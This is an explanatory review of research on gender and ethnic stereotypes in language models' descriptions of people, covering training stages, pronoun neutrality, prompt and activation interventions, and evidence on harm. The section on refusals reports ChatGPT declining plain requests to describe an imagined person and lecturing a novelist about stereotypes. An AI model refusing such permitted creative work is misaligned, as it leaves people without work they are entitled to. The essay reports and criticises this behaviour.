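A base model learns by predicting human writing, so it should reproduce differences that are common in that writing. Studies of amateur fiction, older novels and image prompts all found gender differences, some of them about bodies. Rowe and colleagues' finding that larger models are more stereotyped also fits this explanation. But this evidence shows only that the text and the models share a pattern. A direct test would be to count how often one model's training data mentions women's and men's lips and jaws, then compare those counts with the model's own writing.

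*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) summarises a similar test on occupations. Thaler and colleagues traced links between gender and occupation from Dolma, a public collection of training text, into the model OLMo. The base model's output exaggerated the biases in the text. Instruction tuning reduced some of the imbalance but left the occupational stereotypes in place. If descriptions of bodies follow the same pattern, a slight tendency among human writers to mention women's lips could become a stronger one in a model.

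Developers also choose which text to keep. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), filters that remove low-quality text worsen racial and linguistic biases, because they favour outsiders' accounts of a group over its members' own. Favouring men's writing in a similar way might matter less for gender stereotypes, since female authors on Wattpad wrote them as often as male authors did.

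### Training after the base model

The descriptions may be so flattering because human raters in later training had no reason to mark down compliments. In a rubric OpenAI released for people rating its models' answers, the criterion closest to stereotyping was "Denigrates a protected class". Cheng and colleagues offer this explanation only as a possibility, because the rubric covers different models from the ones they tested. They also point out that people's ethnic stereotypes have become less negative, so the pleasant words could come from the training text.

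Gadhia and colleagues tested the effects of later training directly. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released copies of the base model and of the model after each of three later stages:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers.
- In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better.
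- In reinforcement learning, it earns rewards on tasks that software can check.

Each copy wrote short narratives about workers in 15 occupations. Half of the 19,200 narratives came from prompts that stated the worker's gender, and half from prompts that did not.

The table shows how texts about women differed from texts about men, in standard deviations, when the prompt stated the gender. These figures are the sum of the paper's estimate for the base model and its estimate of the change at each stage. The last column gives the odds that the model made the worker a woman when the prompt left gender open, relative to the base model's odds.

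| Copy of the model | Variety, women compared with men | Positive tone, women compared with men | Odds of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +0.23 | +0.04 | 1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −0.50 | +0.51 | 2.31 |
| After preference training | −0.44 | +0.40 | 2.77 |
| After reinforcement learning | −0.49 | +0.44 | 3.14 |

OLMo 3's base model wrote more varied texts about women than about men, and fine-tuning reversed this. Lutz et al. and Lee et al. had found that instruction-tuned models' texts about women were more alike than their texts about men. In OLMo 3, at least, that sameness seems to come from fine-tuning rather than from the pretraining text.

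The results for tone only partly support the idea that later training favours pleasant words. After every stage of later training, the narratives were less positive than the base model's, by 0.9 to 1.6 standard deviations, possibly because the prompt asked about the worker's challenges and tuned models follow such instructions more closely. But the tone fell less for women, so narratives about them ended up more positive than those about men.

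When the prompt left gender open, texts about women did not become less varied or more positive than texts about men. These differences therefore seem to come from later training combined with a stated gender.

The base model can only continue a text, so its prompt was worded differently from the fine-tuned model's. This could explain some of the overall change after fine-tuning. It is less likely to explain why the gap between women and men changed, since each model's prompt had the same wording for both.

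The experiment's prompts asked mainly about people's competence at their jobs, and it did not measure physical description. It shows that later training can change how differently a model portrays women and men, but not whether training adds or removes words such as "petite". A fall in variety could mean that more of the women are described with the same flowing hair, or just that more are given the same career.

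If the base model made half of the workers in an occupation women, odds 3.14 times as high, as in the last column of the table, would raise that share to about 76 per cent. The margins of error for the three later stages overlap, so only their difference from the base model is clear.

Gadhia and colleagues searched the roughly 2.1 million fine-tuning examples for the cause of the large shift towards women. Female words such as "she" and "mother" were only 7.7 per cent more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men, so neither count explains the shift. Simple word counts in fine-tuning data may be an equally poor guide to how a model will describe bodies.

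### More women, but the same associations

The shift towards women is widespread. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models to open a story about a worker in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. They inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five.

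The models still ranked occupations, from most male to most female, in roughly the order people expect. Chen and colleagues compared each model's ranking with American labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of occupations in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. All ten models' rankings were closer to people's ratings (0.46 to 0.74) than to the labour statistics (0.34 to 0.66).

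For GPT-4o the two figures were 0.57 and 0.54, so about 78 and 77 per cent of the pairs were in the same order. The labour statistics are also coarser, for example giving a single figure for writers and authors, which may explain part of the gap. There is better evidence that the models made many more of the workers women while largely keeping the usual order of occupations.

Chen and colleagues suspect that later training caused the increase, because men were the main characters in 82 per cent of the stories by GPT-2 XL, a model from before such training was common. But GPT-2 XL is also much older and learned from different text. The OLMo 3 experiment is better evidence because it follows one model, and it suggests that later training is only part of the cause. Even the base model overrepresented women, compared with labour statistics, in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and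 colleagues checked.

Mickel and colleagues also found that, on average, models wrote about women more often than men when prompts named an occupation but no gender. But in the first version of the study, words about appearance distinguished women in more occupations than they distinguished men. This is the most direct evidence that models emphasize women's looks even when the prompt doesn't mention women.

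Adding female characters can also spread a stereotype. In a made-up example, a model calls half of its female characters graceful and none of its male characters. If women go from 40 to 80 of every 100 characters, the number of women called graceful doubles from 20 to 40, even though the model is no more likely to describe any given woman that way.

### Naming a gender in the prompt

When a prompt gives only a person's gender, a model may pick details that show it. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) found in *Once Upon a Bias* that even the listener's gender can change a story. They had 16 models write bedtime stories for "my daughter" or "my son" from otherwise identical prompts, and analysed nearly 63,000 of them.

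In stories for sons, words about agency, such as ambition and assertiveness, were 8.5 per cent more common, and words about communion, such as care and connection, were 6.7 per cent less common. Because the prompts differed in only one respect, this is good evidence that the mention of gender caused the difference. The effect is small, though, since a 150-word story for a son contained on average less than half an extra word about agency.

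The researchers counted words for all the characters together, so they can't tell how much of the difference comes from giving daughters a heroine and sons a hero. They did not count words about appearance.

### Refusing to write the description

A model can avoid stereotyping a group by declining to describe an imagined member of it. Cheng and colleagues recommend studying this option because a model may be unable to write a persona from a group label without relying on stereotypes. But this approach can be unreliable. In 2023, ChatGPT's refusal rates for the six prompts were 0, 0, 77, 67, 100 and 100 per cent.

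ChatGPT refused some plain requests for a description. The only two prompts it never refused told it to convey the person's identity without stating it, an instruction that may encourage stereotypes.

Cheng and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained the phrase "language model". This method would miss refusals worded differently and could include answers that gave a warning and then a description. Such errors are still unlikely to explain refusal rates ranging from 0 to 100 per cent.

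Such refusals probably come from instruction tuning, since base models rarely objected to questions in the GAPA study either. A novelist who asks for a description of a White man gets a lecture about stereotypes instead, even though a description with ordinary, varied details would have done no harm.

Models seem to refuse requests for stories less often. In the bedtime story study, Muthukumarana and colleagues discarded 6.4 per cent of the outputs for all reasons, including technical failures, so the refusals their software detected made up at most that share.

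### Favourable counter-stereotypes

Another approach is to describe women as having qualities they are stereotyped as lacking, which may be why GPT-3.5 called women "independent". Cheng and colleagues suspect the same reason for "powerful" and "leader", which GPT-3.5 used distinctively only for Black people.

They object that such a compliment can remind readers of the old stereotype. This draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people expect a speaker to say only what is relevant.

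The same could happen with bodies. "Surprisingly strong for her size" praises a woman's strength but also implies that little was expected of it. "Strong" alone would avoid the problem if the model used it at similar rates for men and women, or at rates that matched real differences in strength.

Models continued to use "independent" for women after GPT-3.5. In Lutz and colleagues' study of five open models, "independent" was among the top ten words for Middle Eastern women but not for any other group.

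A correction can also reverse a stereotype instead of removing it. Mickel and colleagues found that words about family distinguished men in more occupations than they distinguished women, and suggest that developers may have tried to counter the link between women and family. If so, family still separated the genders in the models' writing, but was now linked more often to men.

### Leaving gender out

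Neutral wording avoids a choice between "he" and "she", but it may leave the underlying preference unchanged. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) asked six models to write up to three sentences continuing a story in which an animal says that it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. The prompt never gave the animal's gender, and the study recorded which pronouns the models used for the animal in 23,800 stories.

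The animal had no gender in 57.2 per cent of the stories, because the model wrote "it" or repeated a phrase such as "the bear". The animal was male in 40.6 per cent and female in only 2.2 per cent. More than half of the female animals were cats. The table also shows results from an earlier survey in which 1,327 people continued nearly the same story. The table's last column leaves out the animals without a gender.

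| Writer | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

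In the version with a river, models wrote a female animal 2.8 per cent of the time and people 13.4 per cent, so models were nearly five times less likely to do so. Finkley and colleagues conclude that models were six times less likely, but people saw only the river version, so comparing results from that version alone is fairer.

They argue that neutrality can hide a bias and contribute to the erasure of female characters. The first claim is well supported, because a test that looked only for "he" would make the more neutral models seem fairer than they are. The table gives less support to the second claim, since OLMo 3 was the most neutral model and also had the largest female share among gendered animals, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the smallest. The study also didn't compare the same model with and without a preference for neutral wording. Some of the neutrality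 may just reflect ordinary English, in which people often call an animal "it".

GPT-4o gave most human workers women's names in Chen and colleagues' study of occupations, but in this study it made very few animals female. Whatever increased the number of women in its stories about jobs evidently didn't carry over to its stories about bears and rabbits.

Overall counts could also hide stereotypes about bodies. If a model left out physical description in nine texts out of ten, the count would show little about looks, but the remaining tenth could still describe women's lips and curves and men's jaws and broad shoulders. Wan and her co-authors found that many physical phrases signal gender, so descriptions that avoid "man" and "woman" aren't necessarily neutral either.

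Finkley and colleagues recommend training models to spread genders more evenly across characters. The equivalent for physical description would be to vary the details within each gender, with more short men and tall women, and more mentions of men's lips and women's jaws.

### Rewording the prompt

Users can try this remedy themselves. Lutz and colleagues compared labels such as "a Hispanic woman" with names such as "Ms. Garcia". They also measured how unevenly marked words were spread across their 15 groups by taking the standard deviation of the number of marked words per group. A model with equal counts for every group would score 0.

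Using names instead of labels lowered the score by 3.2 to 11.4 words, depending on the model. Presenting the identity through a mock interview instead of a direct instruction lowered it by 2.6 to 10.0 words. Both effects were statistically significant in all five models. By the paper's estimates, names removed roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the unevenness in self-descriptions.

When an English prompt told OLMo 2 32B to think of a person explicitly labelled as Hispanic, 98.8 per cent of the model's self-descriptions were not in English. When the prompt used a title and surname instead, the figure was 0.0 per cent. The label seems to have led the model to display the person's ethnicity in nearly every text.

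Names may reduce marked words partly because a model doesn't always recognize the group a name suggests. The researchers chose surnames that are common among Black Americans, but a model described one "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. This is less of a concern for gender, since "Ms." and "Mr." make it clear. But the scores combine race with gender and count all marked words, so they don't show how much a name would reduce the use of "petite" or "muscular".

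Adding details to the prompt may also reduce gender bias. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) used five models to generate about 150,000 children's stories and studied how the characters' gender changed with the traits in the prompt. Prompts that included stereotypically masculine or feminine traits produced less bias than neutral prompts, but combining several masculine traits could increase it.

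That study was about the characters' gender, not their appearance. Still, a user who specifies a character's height, build and face leaves the model fewer physical details to fill in. Telling a model to avoid stereotypes is less reliable, since the GlobalBias prompt included this instruction and some of the resulting characters were still stereotyped.

### Editing a model's internals

Researchers can also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Muthukumarana and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.2 3B. They could tell from the activations whether a story was for a daughter or a son, so they replaced the activations for one with those for the other at the last token of the prompt. They compared the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

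None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant effect on words about agency or communion. A model can therefore contain information about gender that researchers can read but can't use to control its writing, at least not by changing that information at that point.

The swap may also have been too limited to work, because it left the word "daughter" or "son" in the prompt, and that word could still influence the story. The original difference between the stories was also small, so a test on 96 pairs of prompts could easily have missed a partial effect.

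*Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports more success with a related method, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to steer it away from biased text. In the published examples, steering clearly changed the text but did not necessarily improve it. After "Women are not suitable for", the steered model continued with "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be", which makes little sense. Another steered sentence still gave men and women different roles.

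None of these experiments on prompts and activations reports a separate result for words about appearance, so their effect sizes can't be applied to descriptions of bodies. A suitable test would have the same model describe many women and men before and after a change, and count how often each physical feature came up for each gender. People would also need to read the new descriptions to check that they still made sense, because a model that wrote nonsense about everyone would show no gender difference.

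## Do these descriptions do harm?

There is little direct evidence either way. A brief search found no experiment that measured people's beliefs or self-image after they read physical descriptions written by a model. In experiments with pictures, some images changed how people judged others or felt about their own bodies, and some had no measurable effect. The argument about harm therefore relies heavily on research into people's own stereotypes and on what someone uses the text for.

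### Why flattering descriptions might do harm

Models' descriptions are mostly flattering, so the argument that they do harm starts from the claim that favourable stereotypes still constrain people. Some psychologists argue that complimenting a whole group sets an expectation for each member and ignores their individuality. If people expect Asian women to be delicate, they may feel that a tall, broad-shouldered Asian woman falls short, even though nobody has insulted her.

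People are also less likely to object to a compliment. Mae and Carlston (2005) found that participants considered speakers who voiced favourable stereotypes less prejudiced than speakers who voiced unfavourable ones. This could make favourable stereotypes easier to spread.

Some experiments have measured how such remarks affect the people they describe. Garcia and colleagues (2006) found that women were angrier after a compliment such as "you did really well for a woman" than after praise that didn't mention their gender. Dardenne and colleagues (2007) found that women did worse on a memory test if they had heard that women were more cultured and sophisticated than men. The result closest to physical description comes from Calogero and Jost (2011), who found that flattering but sexist statements increased women's body shame and their tendency to see themselves as objects.

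All these remarks were about women as a group, so a persona of one petite woman might have a weaker effect or none. Reactions to favourable stereotypes also vary. Oyserman and Sakamoto (1997) found that 52 per cent of the Asian American students they studied reacted negatively to the idea of Asian Americans as a "model minority", while 26 per cent reacted positively.

Another argument is that describing women mainly by their looks treats them as objects. In *Objectification Theory*, Fredrickson and Roberts (1997) argue that girls and women in a culture that sexually objectifies women's bodies learn to see themselves as an observer would. They may then check their appearance constantly, which gives them more occasions for shame and anxiety. Fredrickson and Roberts suggest this could help explain why depression and eating disorders are more common in women.

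In many model-written personas, a woman takes this observer's view of her own waist, lips and hair. But the theory is about sexual objectification, so it applies better to "curvaceous" than to "long hair". The men in these texts also describe their jaws and shoulders from the outside. The objection is strongest where a model mentions a man's job and hobbies but describes a woman only by her body.

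Cheng and colleagues are more concerned with repetition. One petite Asian woman in a story is just a character, but a model that invents much the same woman for thousands of users could narrow readers' idea of Asian women. They also object to describing Black women with "strength" and "resilience", because praising people for enduring hardship can make the hardship seem normal. A popular model can affect the work of many writers at once, whereas a novelist with the same habits would affect only their own readers. This argument assumes that people read enough of these texts to be influenced by the pattern, which the persona studies didn't test.

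### Why they might not

The opposing argument is that many of these descriptions are accurate, useful or harmless. Men are taller than women on average, and nearly all people with full beards are men. A model that ignored these differences would write less believable characters without making anyone's life fairer.

Users also often ask for a vivid physical description. A paragraph about a character's values doesn't help a novelist who wants to know what she looks like. Describing a fictional woman with a favourable word such as "petite" harms no identifiable person, and real women who are petite may be glad to see themselves in a story.

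These are good defences of some descriptions but not of the whole pattern. Average differences can't explain why models mention women's lips and men's jaws, since everyone has both. A vivid picture doesn't require a petite woman either, because a tall woman with a crooked nose would be just as vivid. The lack of an identifiable victim is a strong reason not to condemn a single story, but it doesn't answer Cheng and colleagues, who are concerned about the combined effect of many stories.

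### Are the stereotypes accurate?

Psychologists who study stereotype accuracy ask people to estimate something about a group, such as the share who finish college, and compare the answers with reliable data. They measure how far the estimates are from the true figures and whether the two rise and fall together.

Many gender stereotypes do well on the second measure. In studies with good comparison data, 94 per cent of the correlations between people's average beliefs about gender and the real figures were above 0.5. For individuals' beliefs, the share was 58 per cent. When people were wrong about differences between races, ethnic groups or genders, they underestimated the real difference more often than they exaggerated it. Researchers in this field therefore object to textbooks that treat stereotypes as false by definition.

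Critics reply that stereotypes include value judgments as well as statistical beliefs. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, point out that there is no agreed truth for checking whether one group is better than another. The same applies to calling someone "beautiful" or "elegant".

A high correlation can also hide exaggeration. If every guess is triple the true figure, the correlation is still perfect, so accuracy researchers also measure the size of the errors.

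Another common reply is that a group average doesn't describe every member. Researchers who study stereotype accuracy answer that a belief about a group should be judged against the group, and that people rely mostly on what they know about an individual when they have useful information. But a model asked only to "describe a woman" has no such information, and stereotypes influence people's judgments most when they lack it.

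Inventing people also differs from guessing about them, because a model can get the averages right and still misrepresent both sexes by giving them too little variety, as the earlier height calculation showed.

Guilbeault and colleagues chose to study age because the US census provides real figures. In nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women were younger than men, although the census shows no systematic age difference between women and men at work. In production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but Google's images showed the men as older.

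Accurate pictures can also mislead. On the film website IMDb, female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones, based on their true ages. Viewers would be misled only if they took celebrities as typical of women and men in general.

### Who is harmed, and how?

Some critics think bias research often calls a difference harmful without explaining the harm. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and asked researchers to explain which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Thirty of the papers gave unfair allocation of resources or opportunities as a motivation, but only four proposed ways to measure or reduce it.

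The same researchers also argue that an unfair portrayal can be harmful in itself, even without proof that someone lost a job because of it. They want the reasons for calling a portrayal harmful stated openly so others can examine them.

It is easier to say who might be harmed by some descriptions than by others. Someone could object that calling Asian women "petite" reinforces an image of them as small and submissive, which makes it harder for them to get others to take them seriously. It is much harder to say who is worse off because models give men beards. Perhaps it disadvantages men who can't grow one, but few people would consider that a serious injustice.

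*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) found related problems in four standard tests of stereotyping. Based on samples from each test, it estimated that between 0 and 58 per cent of the items, depending on the test, were free of the flaws it identified. Some items treated true or harmless statements as stereotypes. One item meant to concern race began with a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon.

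The four tests also measure models against different ideals. In one, the ideal model rates stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences as equally likely, while another compares the model's errors with the real share of women in each occupation. A test of physical description would also need an ideal, either describing women and men alike or matching how they really differ.

Marked Words doesn't need a list of stereotypes written in advance, so it avoids some of these problems. But a researcher still has to decide which of the resulting words are stereotypes, and other people may disagree. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people whether everyday objects were stereotypically linked with women or men. Only 13 of the 80 objects were considered stereotypes by most of the people asked about them. Nobody considered "keyboard" a stereotype,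 although earlier researchers had treated its link with men as an example of bias.

### Experiments on readers and viewers

Guilbeault and colleagues tested people and ChatGPT separately. In the experiment on people, they randomly assigned 459 American adults to search Google Images for either occupations or unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. The first group uploaded a picture for each occupation and noted the gender of the person pictured. Both groups estimated the average age of people in the occupations.

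For the same occupation, participants who uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. Comparisons with the control group suggest a smaller gap of about 2.4 years, since uploading a woman's picture lowered the estimate by 1.75 years and uploading a man's raised it by 0.64.

Some of that gap existed without any pictures. People in the control group guessed ages 2.15 years younger for occupations they thought of as mostly female. The gap was 0.84 years larger among people who had searched for pictures, which is the best estimate of what the search added. But participants chose their own pictures, so someone who already imagined young women in a job may have picked a picture to match. A stronger test would assign the pictures at random.

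The paper also concludes that image searches increase bias in hiring preferences. But its main evidence is that people in the control group preferred younger workers for occupations associated with women. They hadn't searched for pictures of those occupations, so they already had this preference.

Wang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see imaginary photo search results with different kinds of mistakes, such as a picture of a woman returned for "oven". They then measured pragmatic harm, which is a change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group, and experiential harm, which is feeling bad about what one has seen.

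In a short experiment, mistakes that fitted a stereotype caused experiential harm, more for women than for men, but the researchers found little immediate pragmatic harm. The results show that people can find a stereotype hurtful without starting to believe it, though the experiment can't rule out slower changes from years of exposure.

For appearance, by contrast, men tended to find it more harmful when the system wrongly linked cosmetics or similar items with men than with women. If a developer simply minimised discomfort, the model might therefore stop describing men who wear makeup. Wang and colleagues conclude that how harmful an error feels can't be the only guide to which errors to fix.

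*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports randomised trials in which seeing inclusive sets of AI-generated face images reduced people's racial and gender biases, and seeing non-inclusive sets increased them. There was no evidence that knowing the faces were AI-generated changed these effects.

In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) had 570 American adults rate job candidates whose applications came with ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces. All participants also rated the same set of candidates with photographs of real people. Those who had seen the AI faces rated the candidates in this shared set as less hireable and less trustworthy, and put fewer of them forward for interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

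The researchers selected AI faces that people found especially attractive, so typical AI faces might have less influence. But generated faces are often attractive even when nobody asks for beauty. People rated faces from each of the 23 image generators in the main comparison as more attractive than photographs, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. This was true of both women's and men's faces.

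Research on body image has produced mixed results. *Your fitness-sharing is a reminder for my poor body* reports an experiment in which women who saw fitness pictures that drew attention to appearance felt worse about their bodies than women who saw travel pictures. Pictures that showed only running performance had no significant effect. *Impact on women's body satisfaction of exposure to postpartum imagery* reports that three groups of 101 to 105 women viewed social media images, and body satisfaction didn't change significantly in any group.

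Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, studied beauty standards in AI-generated images. Sixty women and non-binary people living in the UK rated 1,200 images. They judged that 86.5 per cent showed people with lighter skin and 74 per cent showed people aged 18 to 34. About 22 per cent of the ratings for nudity or sexualisation were in the upper half of the scale. The study didn't measure whether the images changed the raters' beliefs or feelings about themselves.

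Some of those images came from descriptions written by language models, and the rest came directly from short prompts. Ratings of how sexualised and how realistic the images were didn't differ significantly between the two methods.

Results from pictures may not apply to text. A written description leaves readers to imagine a face, so it may not make real people look worse by comparison. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Online images amplify gender bias* that the growing use of images online makes gender bias worse, which suggests that text may have a weaker effect.

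*The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) argues that model-written text could cause stereotype threat, in which people's worry about confirming a stereotype affects their behaviour. It cites experiments in which women performed worse after being reminded of their gender, though psychologists have had trouble repeating some such results. The paper calls for research on text from chatbots.

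Researchers could test the effects of physical descriptions by having one group read 50 descriptions in which nearly all the women are petite, and another group read 50 with a realistic range of bodies. Both groups would then estimate women's heights and rate their satisfaction with their own bodies. Repeating the questions a week later would show whether any effect lasted.

### Fiction, simulated people and decisions

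A description that is harmless in one use can be a serious error in another. In fiction, readers know the character is invented, and the author can change anything that seems clichéd. No real person depends on the character's height being accurate, although a stereotype may still make the story worse, and many similar stories could have the effect that Cheng and colleagues fear.

Accuracy matters more when invented people stand in for real ones. If a company plans a clothing line using customer profiles written by a language model, and nearly all the women in them are slim and petite, it may make too few clothes for larger and taller women. The unrepresentative descriptions would cause this harm even if they didn't change any reader's beliefs or self-image.

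Victims are easiest to identify when these descriptions affect decisions about real people. If a model writes reference letters that call a woman "stunning" and praise a man's leadership, she could lose a job to him. The letter studies found differences in wording but didn't test whether those differences affect whom employers choose.

Guilbeault and colleagues tested ChatGPT on a task closer to a hiring decision. In June 2024, they had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 women's and 16 men's names matched for features such as popularity and ethnicity. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.92 years less experience. The prompts gave no ages or work histories, so these differences came from the model.

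The researchers then had ChatGPT score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, and age helped men more than women, by about 0.04 points per year, or only 0.8 points over 20 years. But young women scored higher than young men.

A gap of under one point could still matter if an employer interviewed only the top few of several hundred applicants. But these applicants were imaginary, and no employer used the scores. Real applicants supply their own work histories, so the model would have less opportunity to portray women as younger or less experienced. The test also covered age and experience, not physique, so it provides no evidence that words such as "petite" or "muscular" affect hiring.
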